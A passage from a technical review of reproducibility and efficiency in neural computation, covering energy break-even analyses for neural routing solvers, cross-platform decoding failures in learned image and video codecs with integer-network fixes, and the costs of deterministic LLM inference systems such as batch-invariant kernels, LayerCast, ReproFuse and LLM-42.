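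The approach also assumes that a GPU's speed at drawing graphics predicts its speed at running a network. Thyssens and colleagues don't test this, and there are reasons to doubt it. A card's graphics scores are the same whatever number format the network uses, but the format can greatly affect how much time and energy the network needs. In *An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers*, Afifi (2026) found that switching a routing network from FP32 to BF16 on one GPU reduced its energy use per problem from 45.52 to 14.09 joules. If the GPU drew about the same power in both formats, the network ran about three times as fast in BF16. Adding the CPU and GPU scores also gives them fixed weights, although one method may do nearly all its work on the GPU and another very little.

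Thyssens and colleagues call their scheme "not yet optimal" and scale CPU and GPU methods separately, so it doesn't put their run times on a common scale. But some of the differences they report are too large for the scaling to matter. On the 128 problems with randomly placed customers, HGS ended 0.0058 percent above the best known distance. The neural method, SGBS with EAS, ended 0.22 percent above it, ahead of FILO at 0.95 percent and LKH3 at 1.14 percent. Most of the methods improved little with more time, so even changing the time limit by a factor of two would be unlikely to put SGBS ahead of HGS.

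### Energy and the cost of training

Energy is a more natural common unit, because a joule is the same on a CPU and a GPU. It also allows a comparison to include training. Afifi calculated how many problems a network must solve before its lower running cost repays the energy spent on training it. If training takes an energy D, and each problem costs the heuristic e_h and the network e_n, the number is

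N = D / (e_h − e_n)

Both methods must also meet a quality requirement. In the main examples, all but the worst few routes had to be no more than 5 percent longer than the best known route.

On a workstation with an RTX A4500 GPU, training a network for problems with 50 customers took 4.62 million joules, or about 1.3 kilowatt-hours. The network then used 6.60 joules per problem, solving 64 at a time. HGS, with ten seconds per problem, used 40.69 joules. The network therefore saved 34.09 joules each time, and

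N = 4,620,000 / 34.09 ≈ 135,500

Sixteen copies of HGS running in parallel would take almost a day to solve that many problems, so the network looks worthwhile for a busy delivery company.

But HGS doesn't need ten seconds to meet the 5 percent requirement. Afifi limited it to ten iterations of its search, and it still met the requirement using only 0.184 joules per problem. The network uses about 36 times as much, so it never makes up for the energy used to train it. The same was true of every other network in the study that met the requirement. If HGS uses energy in proportion to its running time, the network saves energy only when HGS runs for more than about 1.6 seconds per problem.

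The threshold of 135,500 problems is still correct for a company that would otherwise continue to use ten-second HGS runs, but it doesn't show that the network finds acceptable routes with the least energy. The result also depends on the quality requirement. With a limit of 10 percent and 100 customers per problem, a faster way of running one network became acceptable and used less energy than the short HGS run. However, it would need to solve about 103 million problems to save as much energy as its training used.

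Which components are measured can affect an energy comparison as much as the method does. On a second machine, with NVIDIA's GH200, the threshold for 50 customers was only 23,200 problems, partly because Afifi measured the CPU and GPU together. The HGS figures for this machine therefore included the energy drawn by an idle GPU, whereas the workstation figures for HGS counted only the CPU. Neither measurement covered the whole computer at the wall socket or the energy spent on designing the network and tuning its settings.

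McGreivy and Hakim propose a similar calculation in units of time. If generating the training data and training the network take a total time C, the solver takes t seconds per problem at the same accuracy, and the network is s times as fast, the network breaks even after

N = C / (t × (1 − 1/s))

problems. Suppose C is ten hours and t is one second. With s = 1,000, the network breaks even after about 36,000 problems, and with s = 10 after 40,000, so a very large speed-up hardly helps. The speed of the baseline matters much more. If a better solver takes 0.01 seconds instead of one, the 1,000-fold lead falls to tenfold and the network needs four million problems to break even.

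### How one changed score can redirect a search

A search guided by a network's scores is more sensitive to rounding than a network that predicts a flow, because the scores lead to yes-or-no decisions, and each decision determines which options the search considers next.

In its routing tests, SGBS keeps four partial solutions at a time. For each of them, the network picks the four most promising next stops. The program then completes all 16 candidates by always taking the highest-scoring stop, measures the total distances, and keeps the four best. If two stops have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can change the rest of a candidate's route and therefore its total distance. The search can then drop a good partial solution, which it never revisits.

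SGBS examines about 1,200 complete solutions for a problem with 100 customers. If the program still has to place half the customers on average, that makes about 60,000 choices. Suppose only one choice in 100,000 flipped. The chance of at least one flip in a search would be

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^60,000 ≈ 45%

Most flips would probably do no harm, because the search discards most of the routes it examines. A flip can also lead to a better route.

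Choo and colleagues describe SGBS as deterministic, meaning it makes no random choices, but a different batch size could still change its results. The version with EAS also uses random samples and updates some of the network's weights during the search, which requires a backward pass that is often non-deterministic.

Other methods use a network to direct a conventional solver. In *Learning to Segment for Vehicle Routing Problems*, Ouyang, Li and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict which parts of a solution are likely to change. The program locks the remaining stretches of road together to give the solver a smaller problem, then repeats the process with the improved solution. Ouyang and colleagues report speed-ups of two to seven times. In one version, the network picks the parts one after another, and each choice depends on the earlier ones, so one flipped choice can change what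 the solver works on in that round and all later ones. A flip can't produce an invalid route, though, because they prove that any valid solution to the smaller problem is also valid for the original.

To measure the effect directly, one would repeat the same search with only the batch size or GPU changed and count how many routes differ. These routing papers contain only indirect evidence. Thyssens and colleagues ran each method three times. For SGBS with EAS, the average gap on the problems with randomly placed customers was 0.219 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.0065 percentage points. That variation includes random sampling as well as any rounding flips, so flips probably had little effect on the average. The standard deviation doesn't show how many individual routes changed or what would happen on another type of GPU, but HGS was ahead by more than 30 times that amount.

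With a time limit, a search completes fewer rounds on a slower chip and may return a longer route. This affects conventional heuristics too, so giving both methods the same number of seconds doesn't make either result exactly repeatable.

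## Learned compression: a case where one differing bit can ruin the output

A learned codec is a program that compresses data and later restores it, using neural networks for part of that work. A difference in the last bit can make a compressed file unreadable, whereas in route planning and fluid simulation it usually has little effect on the final result. People often compress a file on one device and open it on another, so the encoder and the decoder have to agree across platforms.

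### How the file depends on predicted probabilities

A learned image codec uses a neural network to turn an image into a large set of numbers, then rounds them to integers called symbols. A second network predicts the probability of each possible value of each symbol. An entropy coder then writes the symbols to the file, using fewer bits for more likely values. According to *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022), data with probability p under the model should take about −log₂ p bits, so a symbol with probability 1/2 takes about one bit and a symbol with probability 1/8 takes about three.

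The decoder must compute the same probabilities as the encoder to read the file. The encoder adds side information to the file, which it writes using fixed probabilities that both devices already have. The decoder runs the second network on this side information and, in many codecs, on the symbols it has already decoded. Once the decoder has all the symbols, a third network turns them into an image.

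More accurate predictions produce smaller files. Lu, Shi and Ma (2026) report in *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* that learned codecs outperform the image modes of HEVC and VVC, two recent video standards, on many public benchmarks.

### One wrong boundary

Arithmetic coding, a common type of entropy coding, turns a whole message into one number between 0 and 1. Suppose there are only two symbols, A and B, each with a probability of 0.5. The first symbol selects half of the range, below 0.5 for A or above it for B. The next symbol selects half of that half, and so on. The message BAAAAAAB narrows the range to between 0.50390625 and 0.5078125, and the file can store any number in it, such as 0.505.

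Suppose the decoder puts the first boundary at 0.51 and gets all the others right. Since 0.505 is below 0.51, the decoder reads A. The number lies near the top of A's range, so it reads B next. It outputs ABBBBBBA, which is wrong in all eight places.

If the stored number is further from the boundary, the error takes longer to appear. The table shows how the same faulty decoder reads 0.3. Each position is where the number lies within the current range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top.

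| Symbol | Correct position | Correct symbol | Decoder's position | Decoder's symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | A | 0.300 | A |
| 2 | 0.600 | B | 0.588 | B |
| 3 | 0.200 | A | 0.176 | A |
| 4 | 0.400 | A | 0.353 | A |
| 5 | 0.800 | B | 0.706 | B |
| 6 | 0.600 | B | 0.412 | A |

As a fraction of the current range, the gap between the positions doubles with every symbol because each range is half as wide as the last. A gap of one millionth of the range would grow to the size of the whole range after about 20 symbols. If the codec also uses earlier symbols to predict later ones, the first wrong symbol also makes later predictions wrong.

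Many codecs reduce the risk by rounding their predictions. The network predicts how widely a symbol's values are spread, and the program picks the closest match from a short list of probability tables. A tiny difference in the prediction usually leads to the same table, so decoding fails only if the prediction falls almost exactly on the border between two tables. A decoder that picks the wrong table cannot recover, unlike a language model, which can still reach the right answer after picking the other token in a near tie.

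### Measured failures and integer networks

Ballé, Johnston and Minnen warned in *Integer Networks for Data Compression with Latent-Variable Models* (2019) that entropy coding can "fail catastrophically" if the sender's and receiver's probabilities differ even slightly. A patent on their method, *Data compression using integer neural networks* (2024), shows an image that decodes correctly from the top left corner until a rounding error turns the rest into garbage. In its tests, no files failed when the same platform encoded and decoded them, but a substantial number failed between different CPUs, between different GPUs, and between a CPU and a GPU.

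*Post-Training Quantization for Cross-Platform Learned Image Compression* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) measured how often this happens between an NVIDIA GTX 1060 and an Intel Core i7-7700.

| Test images | Encoded on GPU, decoded on CPU | Encoded on CPU, decoded on GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Kodak (24 images) | 12 failed | 12 failed |
| Tecnick (100 images) | 72 failed | 84 failed |

Half or more of the files were unreadable even though the networks ran in FP32, which removed nearly all the variation in benchmark scores when Yuan and colleagues tested language models.

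Larger images fail more often because they contain more symbols. A Tecnick image has about 3.7 times as many pixels as a Kodak image. If every pixel carried the same risk, a failure rate of 50 percent on Kodak would imply a rate on Tecnick of

1 − 0.5^3.7 ≈ 92%

The measured rates are somewhat lower, so the risk per pixel probably differs between the two sets.

Ballé and colleagues' remedy is to do the calculation in integers. Adding integers gives the same total in any order, as long as no total is too large for its format. Each layer of their network computes

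output = g((H × input + b) / c)

where H, b and c are learned integers and the division rounds to the nearest integer. The function g can simply clip the result to a range such as 0 to 255. For a curved function, the program looks up the answer in a stored table, so it doesn't depend on how each processor calculates the curve. With these networks, the patent reports no decoding failures on any pair of platforms.

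Only the networks that predict the probabilities need to be exact. If the network that draws the final image uses floating point, two devices may show slightly different pixels, but both can read the file. Using integers only where necessary also preserves compression. *Device Interoperability for Learned Image Compression with Weights and Activations Quantization* (Koyuncu, Solovyev and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ballé and colleagues found worse performance when they converted the whole codec to integers.

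Integer conversion can add little to file size. He and colleagues converted the prediction networks of an already trained codec to 8-bit integers, after which none of the 124 images failed in either direction. The files grew by an average of 0.35 percent at equal image quality. When they tried an earlier method by Sun and colleagues on the same codec, the increase was 1.22 percent in one version and 4.04 percent in another that is easier to run on ordinary hardware.

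Koyuncu and colleagues used 16-bit integers in a more complex codec, a candidate for the JPEG AI standard. Larger integers lose less precision but are more likely to overflow the 32-bit totals, and processors handle overflow differently. The researchers therefore scaled the weights so that no total could overflow. All their test images decoded correctly when moved between two types of NVIDIA GPU and an Intel CPU, and files grew by about 0.3 percent.

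An overhead of 0.3 percent hardly matters in a comparison with a conventional codec, but it could matter between two learned codecs. The two best in Lu and colleagues' list differ by only about half a percentage point in savings over the reference codec.

### JPEG AI

Exact prediction is now part of JPEG AI, an international standard for learned image compression published in 2025. A tutorial from JPEG (2025), the committee that developed the standard, lists an "entropy network with bit-exact behavior" among the codec's basic elements. ISO/IEC's *JPEG AI learning-based image coding system* specifies how a decoder must parse a file and reconstruct the image, and refers developers to an official repository for the network weights so that every decoder can use the same ones.

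The standard has a base and a high operating point, which differ in complexity. Antonio Pinheiro, who reports on the committee's work, says the entropy-decoding network now has the same structure in both.

Developers have also applied integer networks to other kinds of data. *Towards Practical Compression of 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2026) uses them to compress three-dimensional scenes and cites a similar method for laser scans.

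### Why integers may not be enough on consumer chips

Integer networks work only if the hardware and its software do the integer arithmetic as specified. Pärnamaa, Lumiste and colleagues (2026) found in *MLVC* that neural processing units (NPUs), which run neural networks in many laptops and phones, often don't. Some NPU software can't compile 16-bit integer networks at all. Some Apple NPUs emulate 8-bit integer arithmetic using FP16. Even on chips with true 8-bit arithmetic, compilers may round intermediate results differently.

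The Microsoft researchers tested DCVC-RT, a leading learned video codec. On a single platform, it needed 69.6 percent less data than Intel's hardware HEVC encoder for the same measured picture quality. But when they encoded a video on an Apple M3 NPU and decoded it on an Intel NPU, the picture was completely corrupted, even when they used the codec's integer version. DCVC-RT's developers had tested it across different GPUs, but only ones made by NVIDIA.

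Pärnamaa and colleagues built a codec, MLVC, that doesn't need identical arithmetic. Its encoder writes the choice of probability table into the side information, so the decoder no longer has to predict it. Sending a separate choice for every symbol would take too much space, so many neighbouring symbols share one. The networks still predict each symbol's average value, but a small error there shifts the decoded value only slightly.

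The picture can still drift because a video decoder builds each frame from earlier ones, so small errors accumulate. The next table shows how the researchers reduced this drift. It gives the change in data needed to match hardware HEVC's picture quality on videos of people talking. The encoder ran on an Apple M3's NPU, and the decoder ran on either an NPU or a GPU. Each row builds on the one above.

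| Version | Decoded on NPU | Decoded on GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Table choices sent in the file | −56.1% | +101.8% |
| Simpler functions between layers | −53.5% | +6.7% |
| Added memory and a better simple function | −61.9% | −39.8% |
| Regular frames that limit drift (final version) | −60.2% | −58.7% |

The first version decoded without a catastrophic failure, but on the GPU it needed twice as much data as HEVC for the same quality. NPUs approximate curved functions in different ways, so replacing those functions with piecewise-linear ones removed much of the drift.

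Averaged over all the test videos, MLVC saved 52.0 percent compared with hardware HEVC, while DCVC-RT saved 69.6 percent. The difference of about 18 percentage points sounds modest, but it means that MLVC needs roughly

(1 − 0.520) / (1 − 0.696) ≈ 1.58

times as much data as DCVC-RT. When people rated the videos, and both codecs had been trained for visual quality, the savings were 75.5 and 81.9 percent, which makes MLVC's files about 35 percent larger. These ratios are approximate because each codec was compared with HEVC and not directly with the other.

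The gap also reflects other changes to the codec, some of which improved compression. In a test that changed little besides sending the table choices, the saving fell from 68.6 to 54.5 percent, so the files grew by about 45 percent. Integer networks add just 0.3 percent, but they only help where integer arithmetic is exact.

Sending the choices raised decoding speed from 75 to 97 frames per second on an Apple M3 Pro, because the decoder no longer had to alternate between running the network and reading symbols.

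Another approach is to send corrections. *Towards Real-Time Neural Video Codec for Cross-Platform Application Using Calibration Information* (Tian, Guan and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that adds data to the file about predictions likely to cause a mismatch. This makes failures rarer but can't rule them out. Pärnamaa and colleagues note that the method's developers tested it on only one 96-frame video in FP32, and found that it failed between devices in FP16, the format NPUs typically use.

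### Comparing codecs that work on only one platform

Most codec comparisons plot file size against picture quality, with encoding and decoding on the same machine. DCVC-RT easily wins such a comparison. When it encodes on one platform and decodes on another, no file size gives a usable picture, so Pärnamaa and colleagues score it as needing an infinite amount of data.

Which result matters depends on the use. A company that compresses and restores its own archive on identical servers could benefit from DCVC-RT's smaller files. Participants in a video call often use different devices, so a codec that requires matching hardware isn't a practical alternative to HEVC there. A fair comparison for video calls would either test decoding on other devices or include the overhead of making it work.

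Conventional compressors don't always work across devices either. *Lessons Learned on the Path to Guaranteeing the Error Bound* (2024) says that the best lossy compressors for scientific data rarely support compressing on a GPU and decompressing on a CPU, or the reverse.

As in fluid simulation, the choice of baseline can also distort the result. HEVC is a standard with many encoders, and Pärnamaa and colleagues compared several that researchers have used as baselines. At equal quality, a fast software setting needed 39.6 percent more data than Intel's hardware encoder, and the slow reference software needed 41.7 percent less. A learned codec could therefore need half as much data as the fast software setting but more than the reference software.

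*Effortless Cross-Platform Video Codec* (2023), for example, avoids predicted probabilities by sending positions in a fixed list of learned patterns. It reported using 5.2 percent less data than HEVC. However, the HEVC baseline had to send a complete frame, which takes up a lot of space, every 12 frames, while the learned codec sent one only every 32. Pärnamaa and colleagues estimate that the learned codec would need about 15 percent more data than hardware HEVC. They have a competing codec, but the unequal settings are a good reason to distrust the original comparison.

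### Compressing text with a language model

A language model can compress text without loss because it predicts the probability of each next token. An arithmetic coder uses these probabilities to encode each actual token, and the decoder runs the same model to recover it. Compression is a much stricter test of reproducibility than greedy decoding, because a small change in probability can move a boundary between the coder's intervals even if the most probable token stays the same.

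Fabrice Bellard's *ts_zip* compresses text with RWKV, a language model with 169 million weights. Bellard says the model runs in a deterministic and reproducible way, so the result doesn't depend on the type of GPU or CPU or on the number of threads. A file compressed on one machine should therefore decompress correctly on another, but he doesn't report which combinations of hardware and thread counts he tested.

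ts_zip stores the weights in 8 bits but does its arithmetic in BF16, so exact decoding doesn't always require integers. Bellard used floating point in an earlier compressor too. *Lossless Data Compression with Neural Networks by Fabrice Bellard* (2020), a blog post, quotes his explanation that he wrote his own C library using only basic 32-bit operations from the IEEE 754 standard. A program that also fixes the order of these operations gets the same bits on every compliant CPU. The developers of *compress zip*, another text compressor, chose integers and stored tables instead, and also promise identical results on any hardware.

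The savings are large. This table compares ts_zip with xz, a widely used conventional compressor.

| File | Original size (bytes) | xz (bytes) | ts_zip (bytes) | Saving over xz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alice in Wonderland* | 152,089 | 48,492 | 21,713 | 55% |
| Linux source code | 9,379,840 | 1,689,468 | 1,196,859 | 29% |
| Wikipedia, first 100 MB | 100,000,000 | 24,865,244 | 13,825,741 | 44% |
| Wikipedia, first 1 GB | 1,000,000,000 | 213,370,900 | 135,443,237 | 37% |

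These sizes exclude the model, which the receiver must already have. At 8 bits per weight, the model is about 169 MB, while ts_zip saves 78 MB over xz on the largest file. Sending the model with that file would more than cancel the saving, although someone who compresses many files needs to send it only once. These well-known texts may also have been in the model's training data, which would make the compression look better than it would be on new text.

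ts_zip is also slow. It processes at most about 1 MB per second on an RTX 4090, so the largest file takes at least 17 minutes to compress and as long again to restore. Bellard doesn't say how much of that time is due to making the results reproducible.

His guarantee covers different hardware but not different versions of the program. He warns users not to expect a new version to open files from an old one, so anyone who archives text with ts_zip should keep the version that compressed it.

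## Tests of remedies: what deterministic inference achieves and costs

Most remedies for varying output fix the order in which a GPU adds numbers. Others let the order vary, but either make the rounding errors so small that they seldom change the output or check the tokens afterwards. All of them take extra time or memory, and few produce the same output on different types of GPU.

### Kernels that ignore the batch

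An ordinary kernel splits long sums only when the batch is too small to keep the chip busy. A batch-invariant kernel must use the same method for every batch. According to *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), always splitting the sums adds unnecessary work on large batches, while never splitting them leaves part of the hardware idle on small ones.

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels for the three operations in a language model that add up many numbers: normalization, matrix multiplication and attention.

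RMSNorm, the common version of normalization, divides the numbers that represent a token by the square root of their average square, so it has to add up the squares. The batch-invariant kernel assigns each token's whole sum to one block of threads, even when there are too few tokens to fill the GPU. Gond and colleagues found this kernel up to 50 percent slower than the standard one.

For matrix multiplication, the batch-invariant kernel keeps one tile size and never uses split-K. In Gond and colleagues' test, it reached at most 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for NVIDIA's library. Part of the gap exists because NVIDIA's library uses newer hardware features that the batch-invariant kernel doesn't.

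Attention is harder to make deterministic because its sums grow with the text, and a kernel that never split them would be slow on long texts. The solution is to split them into parts of a fixed size instead of fixing the number of parts. With parts of 256 tokens, a 1,000-token text always has three full parts and one of 232, however busy the server is. The kernel must also divide a prompt the same way whether or not part of it is cached.

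The scheduler can still cut a part in two. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes two prompts of 6,000 tokens on an engine that processes up to 8,192 tokens at a time and splits attention into parts of 2,048. The first prompt leaves room for 2,192 tokens of the second, which is one full part and 144 tokens of the next. Where that cut falls depends on the length of another user's prompt, so SGLang's developers moved it back to the nearest multiple of 2,048.

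In the Feynman experiment, the new kernels reduced the number of distinct completions from 80 to one. In a separate speed test by Thinking Machines Lab, a job that took 26 seconds in ordinary vLLM took 42 seconds with the new kernels and 55 seconds with a less optimised version.

### The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang

Both engines now offer modes based on this work. According to an older version of vLLM's documentation, its mode required an H100 or a newer NVIDIA GPU. The current version also lists support for NVIDIA GPUs back to the A100's generation, AMD's Instinct series and some Intel GPUs, along with dozens of tested models. When a model is split across several GPUs, vLLM's mode adds their contributions in a fixed order, except for arrays of certain unusual sizes.

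SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar option, which is also off by default. The option works with several attention kernels, but FlashInfer, one of the three most common, can't reuse cached prompts in this mode. In the developers' tests on Qwen3-8B, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and always one in deterministic mode.

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested both engines more strictly and found gaps in both. It compared every bit of the logits on an H200 while varying the batch, the size of the prefill chunks and the use of cached prompts. It also checked whether the engine computes the same logits when it generates an answer token by token as when it reads that answer as part of a prompt.

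With Llama-3.1-8B and the FlashAttention 3 attention kernel, both deterministic modes passed every comparison. When SGLang used the Triton attention kernel instead, only 3 of 384 comparisons between generating and reading matched. With Gemma 3 4B, neither engine fully passed any category. The table shows how many comparisons matched, out of the total, for Gemma with FlashAttention 3.

| Engine and mode | Different batches | Different chunks | Generating or reading | Cached prompts |
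|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| SGLang, default | 81 of 296 | 42 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 2 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |

vLLM's manual lists Gemma 2 among its tested models but not Gemma 3, so these failures don't contradict it. Different logits also don't always change the text. But the results show that a tester can't assume the mode works for a new model.

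Qin and colleagues built an engine, Vosti, which picks its kernels before it starts and never changes them in response to load. They used software to prove that scheduling and caching can't alter a request's logits, given some assumptions about the compiler and hardware. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. It generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode and the default modes of both vLLM and SGLang.

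### LayerCast: 16-bit weights and 32-bit arithmetic

FP32 removes nearly all the variation between platforms but, according to Yuan and colleagues, needs twice the memory and time of BF16. Their remedy, LayerCast, stores the weights in BF16 and converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them. Every BF16 number is also an FP32 number, so the conversion loses nothing, and all the sums then have 24 significant bits. LayerCast uses 34 percent less memory than full FP32. In their tests of LayerCast across GPU types, GPU counts and batch sizes, the output text differed for fewer than 3.4 percent of problems.

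LayerCast doesn't fix the order of addition. NVIDIA's library still uses a different kernel for each GPU, so the results differ in their last bits. Cooper and colleagues ran seven matrix multiplications through LayerCast on an A100, an L40S and an H100, and none gave the same bits on all three. The differences were at most about five millionths of the size of the output, so they rarely changed a token.

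The earlier estimate of the risk of a swap shows how rarely. In BF16, moving to another GPU typically changed the leading token's advantage by 0.063 logits. With LayerCast, the typical change was between 0.000018 and 0.000036. The chance of a swap per token is then roughly

½ × (0.06 to 0.17) × (0.000018 to 0.000036) ≈ 0.0000005 to 0.000003

For an answer of 10,000 tokens, that gives a chance of about 0.5 to 3 percent that the texts diverge. Each extra decimal digit of precision makes swaps about ten times rarer but can't rule them out, because some ties will always be closer. Cooper and colleagues found differing texts in five of twelve combinations of model and benchmark, affecting at most 0.51 percent of the problems.

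### ReproFuse: the same additions on three types of GPU

Cooper and colleagues' own system, ReproFuse, keeps LayerCast's number formats but replaces the matrix multiplication kernels. It follows four rules that together make the order of addition depend only on the shapes of the matrices.

The kernels use the GPU's ordinary FP32 circuits, which follow IEEE 754, instead of tensor cores, whose rounding differs between generations. They take their settings from a fixed rule instead of autotuning, and during decoding these settings stay the same for any batch of up to 64 requests. They split each long sum into parts based on its length, and a second kernel adds the parts in a set order, without atomic additions.

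Cooper and colleagues tested each rule by dropping it while keeping the other three. With all four rules applied, every test case gave the same bits on the three GPUs.

| Rule | Result without the rule | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No tensor cores | None of 9 cases matched on all three GPUs | Typically 2.4 times as long as TF32 in decoding, 5.6 times in prefill |
| No autotuning | 7 of 9 cases matched | Typically 1.4% more time |
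| Fixed splitting, no atomic additions | 50 different results in 50 runs, in 15 of 18 cases | None, and typically 4% faster |
| Same settings for up to 64 requests | Batch size changed the result in 14 of 18 cases | A few percent at a batch size of 32 |

When tensor cores were allowed, the A100 and L40S still agreed in all nine cases, and only the H100 differed. Someone testing only the A100 and L40S could have concluded that tensor cores don't affect reproducibility.

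ReproFuse doesn't cover attention, normalization or the sampler, which picks the next token. When the researchers ran whole models, the A100 and L40S produced identical logits at 98.4 percent of positions, but the H100 matched them at only 9.6 percent, because vLLM uses different attention kernels on the H100. The remaining differences were tiny. Across all twelve combinations of model and benchmark, the generated text differed between GPUs on only one problem, and the final answer to that problem was the same on all three. Repeated runs on the same GPU always matched.

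ReproFuse was 1.17 to 1.43 times as fast as LayerCast on the A100 and H100, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as fast on the L40S. Much of the gain comes from reading less data. LayerCast writes an FP32 copy of each layer's weights and reads it back, while ReproFuse reads the BF16 weights and converts them inside the multiplication kernel.

Reproducible arithmetic can also change which GPU is faster. Without tensor cores, the H100 loses its main advantage, and the L40S has a higher peak speed in ordinary FP32. In a decoding test with 32 requests, the L40S was faster in four of five kinds of layer. Timings from a reproducible mode are therefore a poor guide to how GPUs compare in normal use.

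Two other approaches handle hardware differences without ReproFuse's kernels. The simpler one is to require a single type of GPU. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service whose answers outsiders can check by recomputing them. Each request specifies the GPU generation, driver and software container, and anyone checking the answer must use the same ones.

The more radical approach is to use integers, as learned codecs do. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports a language model that gave identical logits on ARM and x86-64 processors, and an integer matrix multiplication that gave the same bits on a CPU and a GPU. The paper compares its engine's speed only with a slow, single-threaded version of the same engine, so its speed relative to normal GPU inference is unknown.

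### LLM-42: generate fast, then check

A batch-invariant mode slows every request in a batch, even if only one user needs a repeatable answer. Gond and colleagues measured this in SGLang, where eleven ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven required determinism, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and the total fell to 415.

Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens with the ordinary kernels and checks them afterwards. Most kernels add in the same order whenever the shape of the data is the same, so a check that always processes the same number of tokens gives the same result each time. It works as follows for a window of four tokens:

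1. The engine processes the prompt separately from other requests, which gives a repeatable opening token.
2. It generates three more tokens in whatever batch is running.
3. It feeds all four tokens through the model again in one pass of fixed shape and compares the resulting choices with the tokens it generated.
4. If they all match, it keeps them, along with one new token from the check. Otherwise it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, uses the check's choice at that point, and discards the rest.

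The check also overwrites the keys and values in the cache. In Khan and Kumar R's tests of speculative decoding, correcting only the tokens left errors in the cache that changed later text.

A longer window makes each check more efficient but wastes more work when there is a mismatch. Gond and colleagues found that the engine had to recompute 7 percent of tokens with a window of 32 and 46 percent with a window of 256. They eased this tradeoff by checking short windows from several requests in one pass.

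When one request in eleven required determinism, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, 2 percent below the ordinary mode. Even when every request required it, LLM-42 had higher throughput than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and was 6 percent slower in the other. The prototype can't share cached prompts between requests, so it would lose one of the main savings in agent tasks.

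Keeping the batch shape constant avoids the need for checks. Zhao and colleagues' CoRun system processes each prompt alone and fills every decoding batch to its maximum size with dummy requests. One decoding step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. Qi and colleagues used a similar method with groups of four requests, which added 5.4 to 6.9 percent to vLLM's running time. These figures depend on how full the batches are, because a server with fewer real requests has to process more dummy ones.

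### What each remedy secures

| Remedy | Repeated runs | Different batches | Different GPU types | Reported cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant modes of vLLM and SGLang | Same in most tests | Same for many models, but not Gemma 3 | No guarantee | 1.2 to 4.6 times the default running time | H100, H200, several Blackwell GPUs |
| Vosti | Same | Same | No guarantee | Slower than the default modes | H200 |
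| LayerCast | Same in tests | Text almost always the same | Text almost always the same | Reads as much weight data as FP32, with 34% less memory | A100, L40S, H100 |
| ReproFuse | Same in tests | Matrix multiplications the same for up to 64 requests | Matrix multiplications the same, text almost always | Less time than LayerCast | A100, L40S, H100 |
| LLM-42 | Same | Same | No guarantee | 2% of throughput with one deterministic request in 11 | H100 |

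Thinking Machines Lab's kernels aren't guaranteed to produce the same bits on different GPUs, and the output of Ronan's GB300 didn't match that of the other three GPUs even in batch-invariant mode. Comparing an A100 with an H100 therefore requires LayerCast or ReproFuse, but a batch-invariant mode is enough to test a new serving feature on one machine.

### Why reported slowdowns differ so much

Some of the disagreement is only a matter of units. A loss of throughput sounds smaller than the same change expressed as extra time. If throughput falls by a fraction x, the job takes

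1 / (1 − x)

times as long. The loss of 24 to 36 percent that Gond and colleagues measured for SGLang means 32 to 56 percent more time. LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34 percent for the same engine, but that figure is already extra time, so the two results are closer than they look. The next table puts the main measurements of batch-invariant kernels on the same scale.

| Measured by | Test | Running time, default mode = 1 |
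|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | SGLang, 256 requests at a time, H200, two fastest attention kernels | 1.24 to 1.46 |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, 4,096 requests, H100 | 1.32 to 1.56 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | vLLM | 1.62 |
| Qi and colleagues | vLLM, four requests at a time | More than 2 |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, decoding 11 requests | 2.24 |
| Zhao and colleagues | One decoding step for 32 requests | 4.6 |

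The largest slowdowns come from tests that measure decoding with few requests, where standard kernels rely on split-K to keep the chip busy and batch-invariant kernels can't use it. Tests of a whole workload also include prefill, which has plenty of parallel work without split-K. Single operations can slow down much more than any complete system. Zhao and colleagues found that matrix multiplications with long sums and small outputs took up to 36 times as long.

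The model also affects the result. In one decoding step of Qwen3-235B, batch-invariant kernels added 8.6 to 19.2 milliseconds for each of four groups of matrix multiplications, but only 0.2 milliseconds for normalization.

The slowdown from deterministic inference may depend as much on the maturity of the software as on the method. CUDA graphs made SGLang's deterministic mode about 2.8 times as fast, so a test of an early version without them would have shown a much larger slowdown. Reported speed-ups also depend on the baseline, and ReproFuse's is relative to LayerCast rather than ordinary BF16.

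### The objection that determinism hides a model's behaviour

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that deterministic inference is the wrong goal because a language model defines a probability for every possible answer, and showing a single fixed answer hides the others. They report that models that look reliable in one deterministic run often fail when the prompt is reworded, and that rare dangerous outputs appear only when testers draw many samples. Methods that compare several lines of reasoning also work worse if the model always follows the same one.

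These are good reasons not to judge a model by one greedy answer, but they aren't reasons to keep rounding noise. Joshi and colleagues themselves separate deliberate sampling from numerical variation, and an engine can remove the second while keeping the first. SGLang does this by adding random-looking numbers to the logits. For each possible token, it computes a number u between 0 and 1 from the seed and picks the token with the highest value of

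logit / temperature − ln(−ln u)

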